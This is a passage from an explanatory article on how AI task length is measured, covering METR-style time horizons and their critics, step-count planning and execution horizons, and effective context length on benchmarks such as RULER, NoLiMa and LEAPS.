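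| Success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 70% | About 4 minutes |
| 60% | About 3 hours |
| 50% | About 100 hours |

The flat slope also produces a misleadingly short doubling time. For the leading models, Mertens and colleagues found that horizons doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's latest figure of 3.6 months. Yet success on tasks of a fixed length rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate would take more than two years to halve. The doubling time is the log-odds of success lost when a task's length doubles, divided by the log-odds gained each year. Here that is about 0.08 / 0.36, or 0.22 years. With the slope from METR's data, the same yearly gain would double the horizon every 11 months. Because the doubling time depends on the slope, doubling times from domains with different slopes are not comparable, and Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure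 progress by the change in success rates.

A slope of 0.08 per doubling is well below Kwa and Cheng's minimum of 0.25. The steepest of the 22 job families, personal care and service, reaches only 0.12, and half have slopes indistinguishable from zero. By Kwa and Cheng's rule, a time horizon is the wrong metric for this kind of work. Models still did acceptable work on 60% of the examples, so they can do long tasks, and something other than length determines which tasks they fail.

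It is unclear why the two datasets differ so much. METR's shortest tasks explain little of the difference, since leaving them out barely changed METR's slope. Errors in the reported times could flatten a curve, but the typical report would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference. Mertens and colleagues suggest that METR's tasks are unusual in having definite right answers. Subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because the computing and mathematics tasks in their own dataset have a slope of 0.29 per tenfold increase, almost the same as the average.

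The format may matter more. Each task included all the information needed, and models had to answer in 700 words or fewer, without opening files or using software. METR's long tasks require many dependent steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. Evaluators may also struggle to spot faults in a short answer to a week-long task, which would flatten the curve further.

### Records from inside AI companies

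Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares METR-style projections of about 9 and 6 hours at 80% success with the 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The projections are estimates rather than measurements, based on a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI.

The longest 80% horizon on METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 27 times the figure for Google. A good part of the gap therefore comes from extrapolation, though the companies were using newer models, which should have done better.

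The OpenAI figure comes from the company's logs of how its researchers use coding agents. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention, which METR's tests don't allow. In the company's November update, agents succeeded by themselves on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. OpenAI also warned, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026), that part of the rise in success since March may come from researchers delegating different tasks.

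OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check on Naam. A logistic curve through the success rates for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks gives these horizons:

| | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points can't test the shape of a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far below the range of the data. Still, the October figure matches Naam's adjusted one. The table also fits Naam's claim that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than in forecasts based on METR's chart. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. In METR's 2025 paper, the two horizons had grown at the same rate.

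At 50% success, METR's figure of 27 hours for public models is about 12 times OpenAI's October figure. Some of the gaps between METR's contractors and maintainers are at least as wide, so familiarity with the code could explain the whole difference. It probably could not explain all of the gap at 80% success, which suggests that models on real projects are further behind in reliability than in the length of task they can sometimes complete.

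The Google figure comes from a similar chart the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. It covers a single period, so it gives no growth rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the model's safety report, concludes that AI is automating some components of AI research but not significantly accelerating the whole process.

### Realistic tasks and kinds of difficulty

Well before these records appeared, critics doubted that METR's tasks resemble real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites the METR paper's own list of differences between the two. A computer can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, few tasks penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the model changes it. The METR paper combined 16 such factors into a messiness score. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks, and Witkin thinks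 this should have been the headline result.

Witkin also examined 35 of the 46 task families that METR took from HCAST, its main collection of software tasks. Eleven of the 35 had public solutions and another ten were public but had no public solutions, so models might have seen some of them in training. Leaving out the public tasks lowered Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, but METR found no sign that memorisation was the cause.

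The human times draw the harshest criticism. METR found most of its baseliners through its staff's professional contacts and paid them $50 to $100 an hour. Witkin objects that hourly pay rewarded them for working slowly, but the bonuses Witkin describes weaken this objection. On a task that takes two hours on average, someone paid $100 an hour could earn an extra $100 by succeeding and another $200 by being the fastest. Working an extra hour would earn another $100 but put the $200 bonus at risk. The small, unrepresentative sample is a better reason to doubt the times, especially when a horizon is read as the hours a typical engineer would need.

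Scholl, in *The “Length” of “Horizons”* (2025), questions whether time can measure difficulty at all. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's achievement three-fifths as hard. Tasks can demand physical effort, calculation, persuasion or scientific insight, and Scholl doubts that hours can measure them all on one scale. The results for video questions and office work support his doubt. Within METR's software suite, however, human time does predict which tasks models fail, which is enough for a metric of that domain.

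Scholl also objects that a benchmark can include only problems for which the test-maker knows exactly what counts as a solution. Many important problems are hard because nobody knows that yet. Developers can also train models on any problem with a checkable answer. Benchmarks would then overstate what AI can do, and progress on them might reveal little about when AI will make original discoveries. Scholl compares forecasting those discoveries from benchmarks to predicting the Moon landing from Stone Age canoeing records.

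One reader replied in the comments on the essay that METR's result is an observed trend that doesn't depend on a theory of difficulty, and that success had grown at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks. This is a fair defence of the growth rate for software, but it doesn't cover work that no benchmark includes.

METR concedes much of the criticism. On its page about the metric, it says it expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Kwa acknowledges in a note that test-makers tend to choose tasks they expect models to be able to do within a year or two. Kwa also grants that it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overstate real-world performance, because AI companies train on gradable tasks of their own.

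Kwa still trusts the growth rate. Task lengths in the suite vary by a factor of about 10,000, so Kwa thinks even errors that grew with task length would have had little effect on it. But most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, and a systematic error in those estimates could make progress in 2025 look faster or slower than it was.

METR had predicted from the growth rate that the horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, by 2030. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from its November 2026 level of 27 hours, it would reach 167 hours before the end of 2027. A model with that horizon might still be unable to do a person's job for a month, because METR's tasks are all self-contained and most month-long projects require working with other people.

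## Planning horizon as a count of steps

Researchers can measure a task's length by counting its steps instead of timing how long people take to do it. They often call this count a planning horizon, a term used for three different quantities.

| Meaning | One unit | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead an agent looks when choosing | One time step: a choice and its immediate result | A setting that the designer picks |
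| How long a plan it can construct | One action from a fixed list | The length of a written plan that would work |
| How many dependent steps it can execute before failing | One operation, as the experimenter divides the task | Reliability over a long run |

### Looking ahead and writing plans

The first meaning comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The designer picks a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward *k* steps away counts for γ^*k* of its value. The weights on all future steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), which *POMRL* (2022) and many other works use as the effective planning horizon. This horizon is 100 steps at γ = 0.99 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) instead counts how many steps it takes to cover all but a fraction ε of the total weight, which gives ln(ε)/ln(γ). At γ = 0.99, that is 69 steps if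 ε is 50% and 458 if ε is 1%.

A designer can make an agent look further ahead by raising one number, the discount factor γ. This changes which outcomes count, but it does not make the agent more capable. In an example from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one path gives rewards of 0, 50 and −50, in that order. Its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is 12.5 at γ = 0.5 but only about 0.5 at γ = 0.99. The agent takes this path at intermediate values of γ and a different one at very low or very high values.

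The length of a plan is a better measure of ability, but only slightly. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models 360 new problems from eight domains and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose results they added later, solved 245 problems, against 234 for the best conventional planning program. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. Several valid plans had more than 200 actions, and the longest, by GPT-5, had 1,729.

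That record came from Miconic, a set of lift-scheduling problems. Each of the three conventional planners solved all 45, so a long plan there is not necessarily hard to find. GPT-5 solved 35 problems in Miconic but only 15 of 45 in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Corrêa and colleagues also accepted any plan that worked, so unnecessary steps would add to a plan's measured length. The share of problems solved is a better guide to planning ability than the longest plan.

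### From success per step to a number of steps

The third meaning, the execution horizon, has a simple formula. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, regardless of what came before, and a single error ruins the task. It completes *H* steps with probability *p*^*H*. Setting this equal to a target success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Success per step | Log-odds per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
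|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 4.6 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising per-step accuracy *p* from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a single-step benchmark score but multiplies the horizon by about ten. When *p* is close to 1, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The horizon can therefore keep growing without limit as accuracy approaches 100%.

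*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is. If the horizon doubles every year, success per step might go from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75%, with a smaller gain each time. The argument is a good one for anyone who needs long chains of work, but it does not make the count of steps the true scale of capability. In the table, each tenfold gain in steps adds about 2.3 to the log-odds, so the same progress is exponential in steps, steady in log-odds and slowing in percentage points.

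### Ord's half-life model

The same formula works with minutes in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an AI agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. The agent's 50% time horizon is then a half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a 69th.

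One attraction of the model is that its predictions don't depend on how a task is divided. An agent with a half-life of 60 minutes has an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and a 50% chance of completing six in a row, the same as its chance of completing one 60-minute task. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one of them fails the whole task.

Ord drew this curve over METR's results for six agents. It fitted some agents better than METR's logistic curve and others worse, and did about as well overall with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, while the curve predicts 0.32. The curve fitted human results less well. Given people's 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, it predicts 6% success on 12-hour tasks, but people still succeeded on more than 20% of them.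 Ord did not run a formal statistical test and called for one.

In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length *t* is exp(−(*t*/λ)^*k*). The failure rate is constant if *k* = 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The analysis estimated *k* at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, lowering *k* from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to 3 seconds. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at such high success rates are deeply uncertain.

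An agent's failure rate per minute can appear to fall across longer tasks even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes for some agent, and the other half 100 minutes. The agent's average success rate is 47% on 30-minute tasks and 34% on 60-minute ones. If all tasks had the same half-life, it would drop from 47% to 22%. The failure rate seems to decline because most of the successes on longer tasks come from the easier tasks.

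*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) avoids this problem by using repeated runs. If the failure rate within each task is constant, two runs of a task should both succeed as often as one run of a task twice as long. In METR's two public datasets, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. All five leading models in the older dataset and nine of ten in the newer one showed signs of a rising rate. But when Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer dataset that people had timed, none of the ten models showed signs of a rising rate.

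The method assumes that runs of the same task fail independently and that longer tasks have the same mix of difficulty per minute as shorter ones. Even a real rise in the failure rate could occur because a task's difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need to complete it, rather than because agents get worse as they work. Distinguishing between these explanations would require runs of the same task at several lengths, which METR's data don't include.

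### Execution with the plan supplied

Sinha and colleagues controlled task length directly. They gave models a dictionary that assigned each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running total. The prompt contained the plan and all the knowledge needed, so the models only had to execute the plan.

When answering without written reasoning, five of seven small open models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant success rate of 99% per turn, that drop would have taken 69 turns.

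Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. They replaced the models' earlier answers with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the history contained more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters also got worse as errors were added, but they were almost perfect after a fully correct history, so length alone did not cause the decline. The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, whose accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

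Reasoning also let models handle far more words in a single turn. At an 80% success rate, GPT-5 handled 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Under the constant-rate formula, these results imply a success rate per word of about 99.99% for GPT-5 and 99.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points per word produces an 18-fold difference in the number of steps.

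Later experiments are also evidence against a constant error rate per step. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested twelve models on tasks such as permutation puzzles, which require tracking an exact arrangement through a series of operations. Without tools, the models' accuracy fell to 50% at 19 to 31 steps. GPT-4o was 78% accurate at 10 steps. At a constant error rate it would have been 47% accurate at 30 steps, but it was only 34% accurate. Guo and colleagues say the extra errors occur because attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, becomes less precise as the reasoning grows longer.

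Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reached a similar view from 200,000 prompts covering arithmetic, list reversal and puzzles. They propose that small errors in attention build up until they cross a threshold. In one simple case of their formula, accuracy at length *n* is

1 − exp(−1/(*r n*²)),

where *r* is a noise rate. If this curve passes through 50% at 100 steps, it gives 94% at 50 steps and 16% at 200, while a constant error rate gives 71% and 25%. The formula fitted most tasks well but failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, until the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer.

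Earlier mistakes can't explain all of the decline. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) counted only steps with an error-free history, and the error rate still rose more than tenfold after step 200. That result is based on very few errors, for example 3 in 2,682 steps before that point and 5 in 385 after it.

### What counts as a step

Splitting every action into ten equally reliable parts multiplies the horizon by ten. An action that succeeds 99% of the time becomes ten parts that each succeed 99.9% of the time, and a horizon of 69 actions becomes one of 690 parts. This is harmless in itself, like converting metres to decimetres, because every model's horizon grows by the same factor.

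Real tasks don't divide so evenly. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many words they gave the models per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with turns of medium size. So the way a task is divided can change how models compare, which a change of unit alone could not do.

Steps also differ in difficulty. A task with 100 steps, each with a 99.9% chance of success, has a 90% chance of success overall. If one of those steps has only a 50% chance, the overall chance falls to 45%, although the number of steps is the same.

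When agents choose their own actions, the count depends on the agent as well as the task. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 48% of 77 long computer tasks, more than any other model tested. On tasks that involved reconstructing software, its successful runs took a median of 37 steps, against 67 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Early in long runs, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's commands repeated an earlier one, compared with 28% for GPT-6 Astra. Ranking these two models by the length of their runs would therefore put the weaker one first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the steps a task requires from the steps an agent takes, because repeated failures can turn a task that requires 20 operations into a run of 80.

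The formula also fails when an agent can recover from its errors. If an agent has 99% success per step but immediately catches and repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective success rate is 99.9% and its horizon is 693 steps instead of 69. A single-step benchmark that didn't allow corrections would not measure this gain.

### Puzzles that fix their own steps

The rules of some problems define a step, which makes it a natural unit. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. Progress can still be counted in either disks or moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so if a model could solve the puzzle with one more disk each year, its progress would be linear in disks and exponential in moves.

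*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had rarely got past five or six disks, or 31 to 63 moves. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning, and made separate calls for every move. Each call contained only the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The system discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted and counted the rest as votes until one answer led by three.

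The formula for a single attempt would give a model with 99.9% success per move a horizon of 693 moves. With voting, if the votes are independent and there is only one competing wrong answer, success on each move becomes

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³).

The error rate falls to about one in a billion, and the 50% horizon rises to roughly 690 million moves. Some errors in the experiment were correlated, so the real figure would be lower. But the horizon grew greatly without any change to the model, so it measures the whole system. The system also made at least three calls per move, so counting calls instead of moves would give a different length for the same solution.

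Results on puzzles carry over only to work with a similar structure. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and took the definition of a step as given. Every move had one right answer, and a short description of the disks contained everything the model needed for the next call. Few office projects divide into steps like these. Sinha and colleagues likewise describe success on their addition tasks as necessary but not sufficient for long execution in real work.

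The number of steps a model can handle doesn't carry over from one task to another either. On *ExeWorldBench* (2026), where models write code for working 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's scores at 13 steps were about a fifth of its scores on short sequences, whereas GPT-5, a much older model, could do 2,176 additions. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell less when it ran in Codex CLI, OpenAI's program for coding agents, so the software around a model affects its horizon here too.

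*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu et al., 2026) proposes a comparison that does not treat all steps as equal. Evaluators would test each stage of a long task separately, then use those results to predict success on the whole task. If five stages each have a 90% success rate, the prediction is 59%. The paper defines the horizon residual as the natural logarithm of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate. For an agent that completes the full task 40% of the time, the residual is about 0.39. A residual of zero would mean that the task's length added no difficulty beyond that of its separate stages, while a positive one could mean that earlier steps made later ones harder. Finding the cause would take further experiments, and the residual would still depend on where evaluators drew the boundaries between stages.

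## Context length in tokens

Some tasks are long because they take many steps, and others because they involve a lot of reading. AI developers measure the amount of reading in tokens, which are the pieces a program called a tokeniser cuts text into. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is four tokens for every three words. A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can work with at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that everything in a request counts towards it, including instructions, earlier messages, documents and images, as do the model's reasoning and answer.

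Leading models from three developers have windows of about a million tokens, or 750,000 words.

| Model | Context window (tokens) |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000, of which at most 922,000 can be input |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Up to 1,000,000 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,048,576 |

The first figure comes from Anthropic's page, the second from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and the third from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026). The figure for Gemini 4 Carbon comes from AI Toolbox (2026), a third-party guide.

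Developers choose the size of the context window, and the same model can have more than one. Claude Opus 4.8 accepts a million tokens through Anthropic's API, but *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a limit of 500,000 for the chat app. Cost is one reason to set a limit. *You don't need long context* (2026) found that on leading open-weight models, a token generated late in a long context can cost up to seven times as much as an early one. OpenAI doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra when a prompt exceeds 272,000 tokens.

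The size of a context window shows how much text a model will accept, but not how accurately the model will use it. Anthropic rejects inputs that exceed the window, but warns that accuracy falls as the number of tokens grows, well before the input reaches the limit. Training on long inputs does not guarantee good results with them either. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes an open model that was trained partly on inputs of 256,000 tokens and tested on inputs of up to 128,000, and cautions that the scores do not establish how well the model would do at 256,000.

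Ranking models by window size would also give strange results. Epoch AI lists a window of 2 million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in May 2024, and 10 million for Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025. Llama 4 Scout's window is ten times as long as that of Claude Fable 5.2, a far more capable model.

### Effective context length

A better measure of skill is effective context length, the longest input at which a model keeps a stated accuracy on a stated task. Measuring it takes four steps:

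1. Choose a task that the model does well with a short input, such as answering a question from one paragraph.
2. Lengthen the input with other text, and keep the question and the relevant paragraph the same.
3. Run many such questions at each length and record the accuracy.
4. Find the length at which accuracy falls below the chosen threshold.

The second step requires care because a longer input often makes the task harder. The database company Chroma tested 18 models on tasks whose difficulty stayed the same as the input grew, and the models' performance still varied with input length.

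The result depends heavily on the task and the threshold. In an invented example, one model looks for a single fact in some texts and combines five facts in others.

| Input length (tokens) | Find one fact | Combine five facts |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 99% | 92% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 84% |
| 64,000 | 95% | 71% |
| 256,000 | 91% | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 38% |

With a threshold of 90%, the model's effective length is 256,000 tokens for finding one fact and 4,000 for combining five, a 64-fold difference. Lowering the threshold to 70% raises the effective length for combining five facts 16-fold, to 64,000 tokens.

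### RULER and NoLiMa

In many early tests, a model had to answer a question about a sentence (the "needle") planted in a long document (the "haystack"). *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which instead tests models on whole novels, argues that these tests are a poor proxy for real work. The planted sentence is easy to find because it has nothing to do with the text around it.

*RULER* (2024) added other kinds of needle and other artificial tasks, and compared each model's advertised length with its effective length. Its threshold for effective length is the score that an older model, Llama 2 7B, gets on 4,000-token inputs, which averages 49.7% on RULER's two question-answering tasks. The last column below applies a stricter threshold of 70% to the same scores (K means thousand).

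| Model | Advertised | Effective, RULER's threshold | Effective, 70% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 1,000K | More than 128K | At least 128K |
| Yi (34B) | 200K | More than 128K | 8K |
| GPT-4 | 128K | 128K | 16K |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128K | 64K | 32K |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 128K | 64K | 16K |

Under RULER's threshold, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 could use half of their advertised context length. The stricter threshold cuts Yi's effective length at least 16-fold and puts Llama 3.1 ahead of GPT-4. Even the ranking of models by effective length is therefore unreliable unless the threshold is fixed. RULER tested only up to 128,000 tokens, so most of Gemini's advertised million-token context went untested.

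In many earlier tests, the question and the needle share words, so a model can find the answer by matching them. NoLiMa (Modarressi et al., 2025) removed this shortcut. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example. In the needle, a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who in the text has visited Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

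This change greatly reduces the length that small models can use. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two small models on both NoLiMa and a RULER question-answering task.

| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER | 86.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% | – |
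| Qwen3-4B, RULER | 85.2% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% | – |

If a length counts as usable when the model keeps at least half of its 4K score, both models can use at least 64K tokens on the RULER task. On NoLiMa, the larger model can use 16K and the smaller one 8K. Epoch AI lists context windows of about 130K for most Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models, roughly 8 to 16 times those NoLiMa lengths. A relative threshold separates the effect of length from the difficulty of the question, but it doesn't show that both models got most NoLiMa questions wrong even at 4K.

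Scores also depend on which irrelevant text fills the context. *UNREAL* (2026) added irrelevant passages to NoLiMa questions, some chosen at random and others by a search for text related to the question. The related passages lowered scores more than the same number of random ones.

### Growth from 2023 to 2025

In 2025, Epoch AI compared growth in window size with growth in usable input. The longest windows had grown about 30-fold a year since mid-2023, with a 90% interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. Epoch AI measured usable input with two benchmarks. Fiction.liveBench tests the understanding of stories, and MRCR requires a model to retrieve a particular passage from a long conversation that also contains a similar one. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fitted a straight line to each model's accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which the line crossed 80%. It then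 averaged the two lengths for each model.

| Model | Window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 10,000,000 | 464 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,000,000 | 2,434 |
| o3 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 1,000,000 | 877,000 |

On this measure, o3 could use about 270 times as much text as Llama 4 Scout, even though o3's context window was one-fiftieth the size. The best models' usable context length had grown more than 250-fold in nine months. Epoch AI estimated the growth at 3,000-fold per year, but with an interval of 200-fold to 20,000-fold.

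A modest improvement in accuracy can produce multiples this large. If accuracy falls by 5 percentage points with each doubling of the input, a model that is 10 points better at every length has a usable length four times as long. If accuracy falls by only 1 point per doubling, the same improvement multiplies the usable length by 1,024. The doubling times of time horizons depend on the slope of the curve in the same way, as the results on office work showed.

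Flat curves also make the estimates unstable. Epoch AI's data include two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version date, 25 March. One has a usable length of about 123,000 tokens and the other about 14,000. The choice of task affects the estimates even more. On a harder version of MRCR, with seven similar passages instead of one, the June release of Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 80% only at 8,000 tokens. Epoch AI warns that its measure is far from a test of all long-context abilities.

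Frontier context windows have since grown much more slowly. The leading models of late 2026 still have windows of about one million tokens, like Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas another year of 30-fold growth would have brought them to 30 million. Accuracy within the window has kept improving. In August 2026, Google DeepMind reported an average score of 97.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash at 128,000 tokens on a newer, eight-needle version of MRCR.

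### Long-input tests in 2026

Finding facts in a long text is now close to a solved problem for the best models. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated at the frontier. The open question is what else models can do with so much text. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *LEAPS*, tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and distinguished three abilities:

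- **Recall** is finding a fact that the text contains.
- **State tracking** is working out how things stand after a series of changes. In one task, a hundred tables each have five cups and three balls, and the model reads a long list of swaps before it has to locate the balls on one table.
- **Pattern learning** is making a prediction from many examples, such as a chess player's next move from a record of that player's earlier games.

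A longer input adds irrelevant text to a recall task, operations to a state-tracking task and evidence to a pattern-learning task. Some models improved at pattern learning at moderate lengths, but most got worse at longer ones, even though the added evidence should in theory make the task easier.

At 512,000 tokens, the leading models had nearly perfect recall, but on three of the state-tracking tasks, including the one with cups, they often did no better than a simple guessing rule. Testing only short inputs would have hidden how much these models differ. At 8,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all averaged between 2.04 and 2.07 standard deviations above the mean of all results on the state-tracking tasks. At 128,000 tokens, they averaged 1.28, 0.82 and 0.52, respectively.

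Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking and limited their reasoning to about 16,000 tokens. A model allowed to write a short program could probably follow the cups without error. The results therefore describe what models can do by reading and reasoning alone. Stronger models have come out since.

Their results on older benchmarks show how much effective length can vary for one current model. The table below gives scores for Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model whose context window NVIDIA lists as 256,000 tokens. GraphWalks, an OpenAI benchmark, tests whether a model can follow links through a network described in the input. This version of MRCR has four needles.

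| Task | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length at 75% | Effective length at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 | At least 128K | At least 128K |
| GraphWalks | 75.1 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 42.7 | 32K | 64K |
| MRCR | 91.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 | 8K | At least 128K |

The model can use four times as much text on GraphWalks as on MRCR when the threshold is 75%, but at least twice as much on MRCR as on GraphWalks when the threshold is 60%.

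Stronger models extend these limits, but the differences between tasks remain. According to Agentpedia's summary of Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens on a GraphWalks task that asks only for direct links to a given point, and 79.4 on a harder one that asks for everything a certain number of links away. On the harder task, Mythos fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, while Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Interpolating as Epoch AI did, with a threshold of 80, gives a context length of about 950,000 tokens for Mythos and 400,000 for Opus. Mythos therefore leads by 5 points at 256,000 tokens but has more than twice the context length by this measure.

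### Tokens as a unit

Developers state the size of their context windows in tokens, but they use different tokenisers, which split the same text differently. Yen and colleagues measured length with Llama 3's tokeniser, and an input of 512,000 tokens often came to more than 600,000 for other companies' models. If a million-token window holds 750,000 words with Llama 3's tokeniser, it would hold about 640,000 with one that needs 17% more tokens for the same text. A fair comparison has to convert tokens to a common unit, such as words or bytes. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) sets its input lengths in characters for this reason, from 10,000 to 1 million.

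Two million words are twice as much text as one million, but the work a text requires can grow faster or slower than its length. Suppose a contract has 1,000 clauses. Finding the one that mentions a certain date means checking up to 1,000 clauses, while finding any two that contradict each other means checking up to 499,500 pairs. If the contract doubles in length, the work of finding the date doubles, but the work of finding a contradiction roughly quadruples. Google Cloud's *Long context* advertises retrieval above 99% for Gemini's million-token window, which is relevant to finding the date but is little evidence of how well the model finds contradictions.

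Difficulty can also change while the length stays fixed. In another LEAPS task, models track piles of coins as coins are added, removed or swapped between piles. Raising the share of swaps from 10% to 90% cut scores by as much as half on shorter inputs, with no change in the number of tokens.

### Working beyond the window

A model can work on a task that is larger than its context window. A search tool can select the relevant passages, a program can replace earlier text with a summary (compaction), and the model can keep notes in files. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long-running tasks and improves its work using its own notes, although its window holds only one million. The system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi needed very little context for each call.

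Models can give better answers when they read less. On LOFT, another long-input benchmark, *UNREAL* found that a model did better with selected passages than with the full text, whatever the size of the selection. *You don't need long context* found that leading models lost little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when frequent compaction kept their contexts short.

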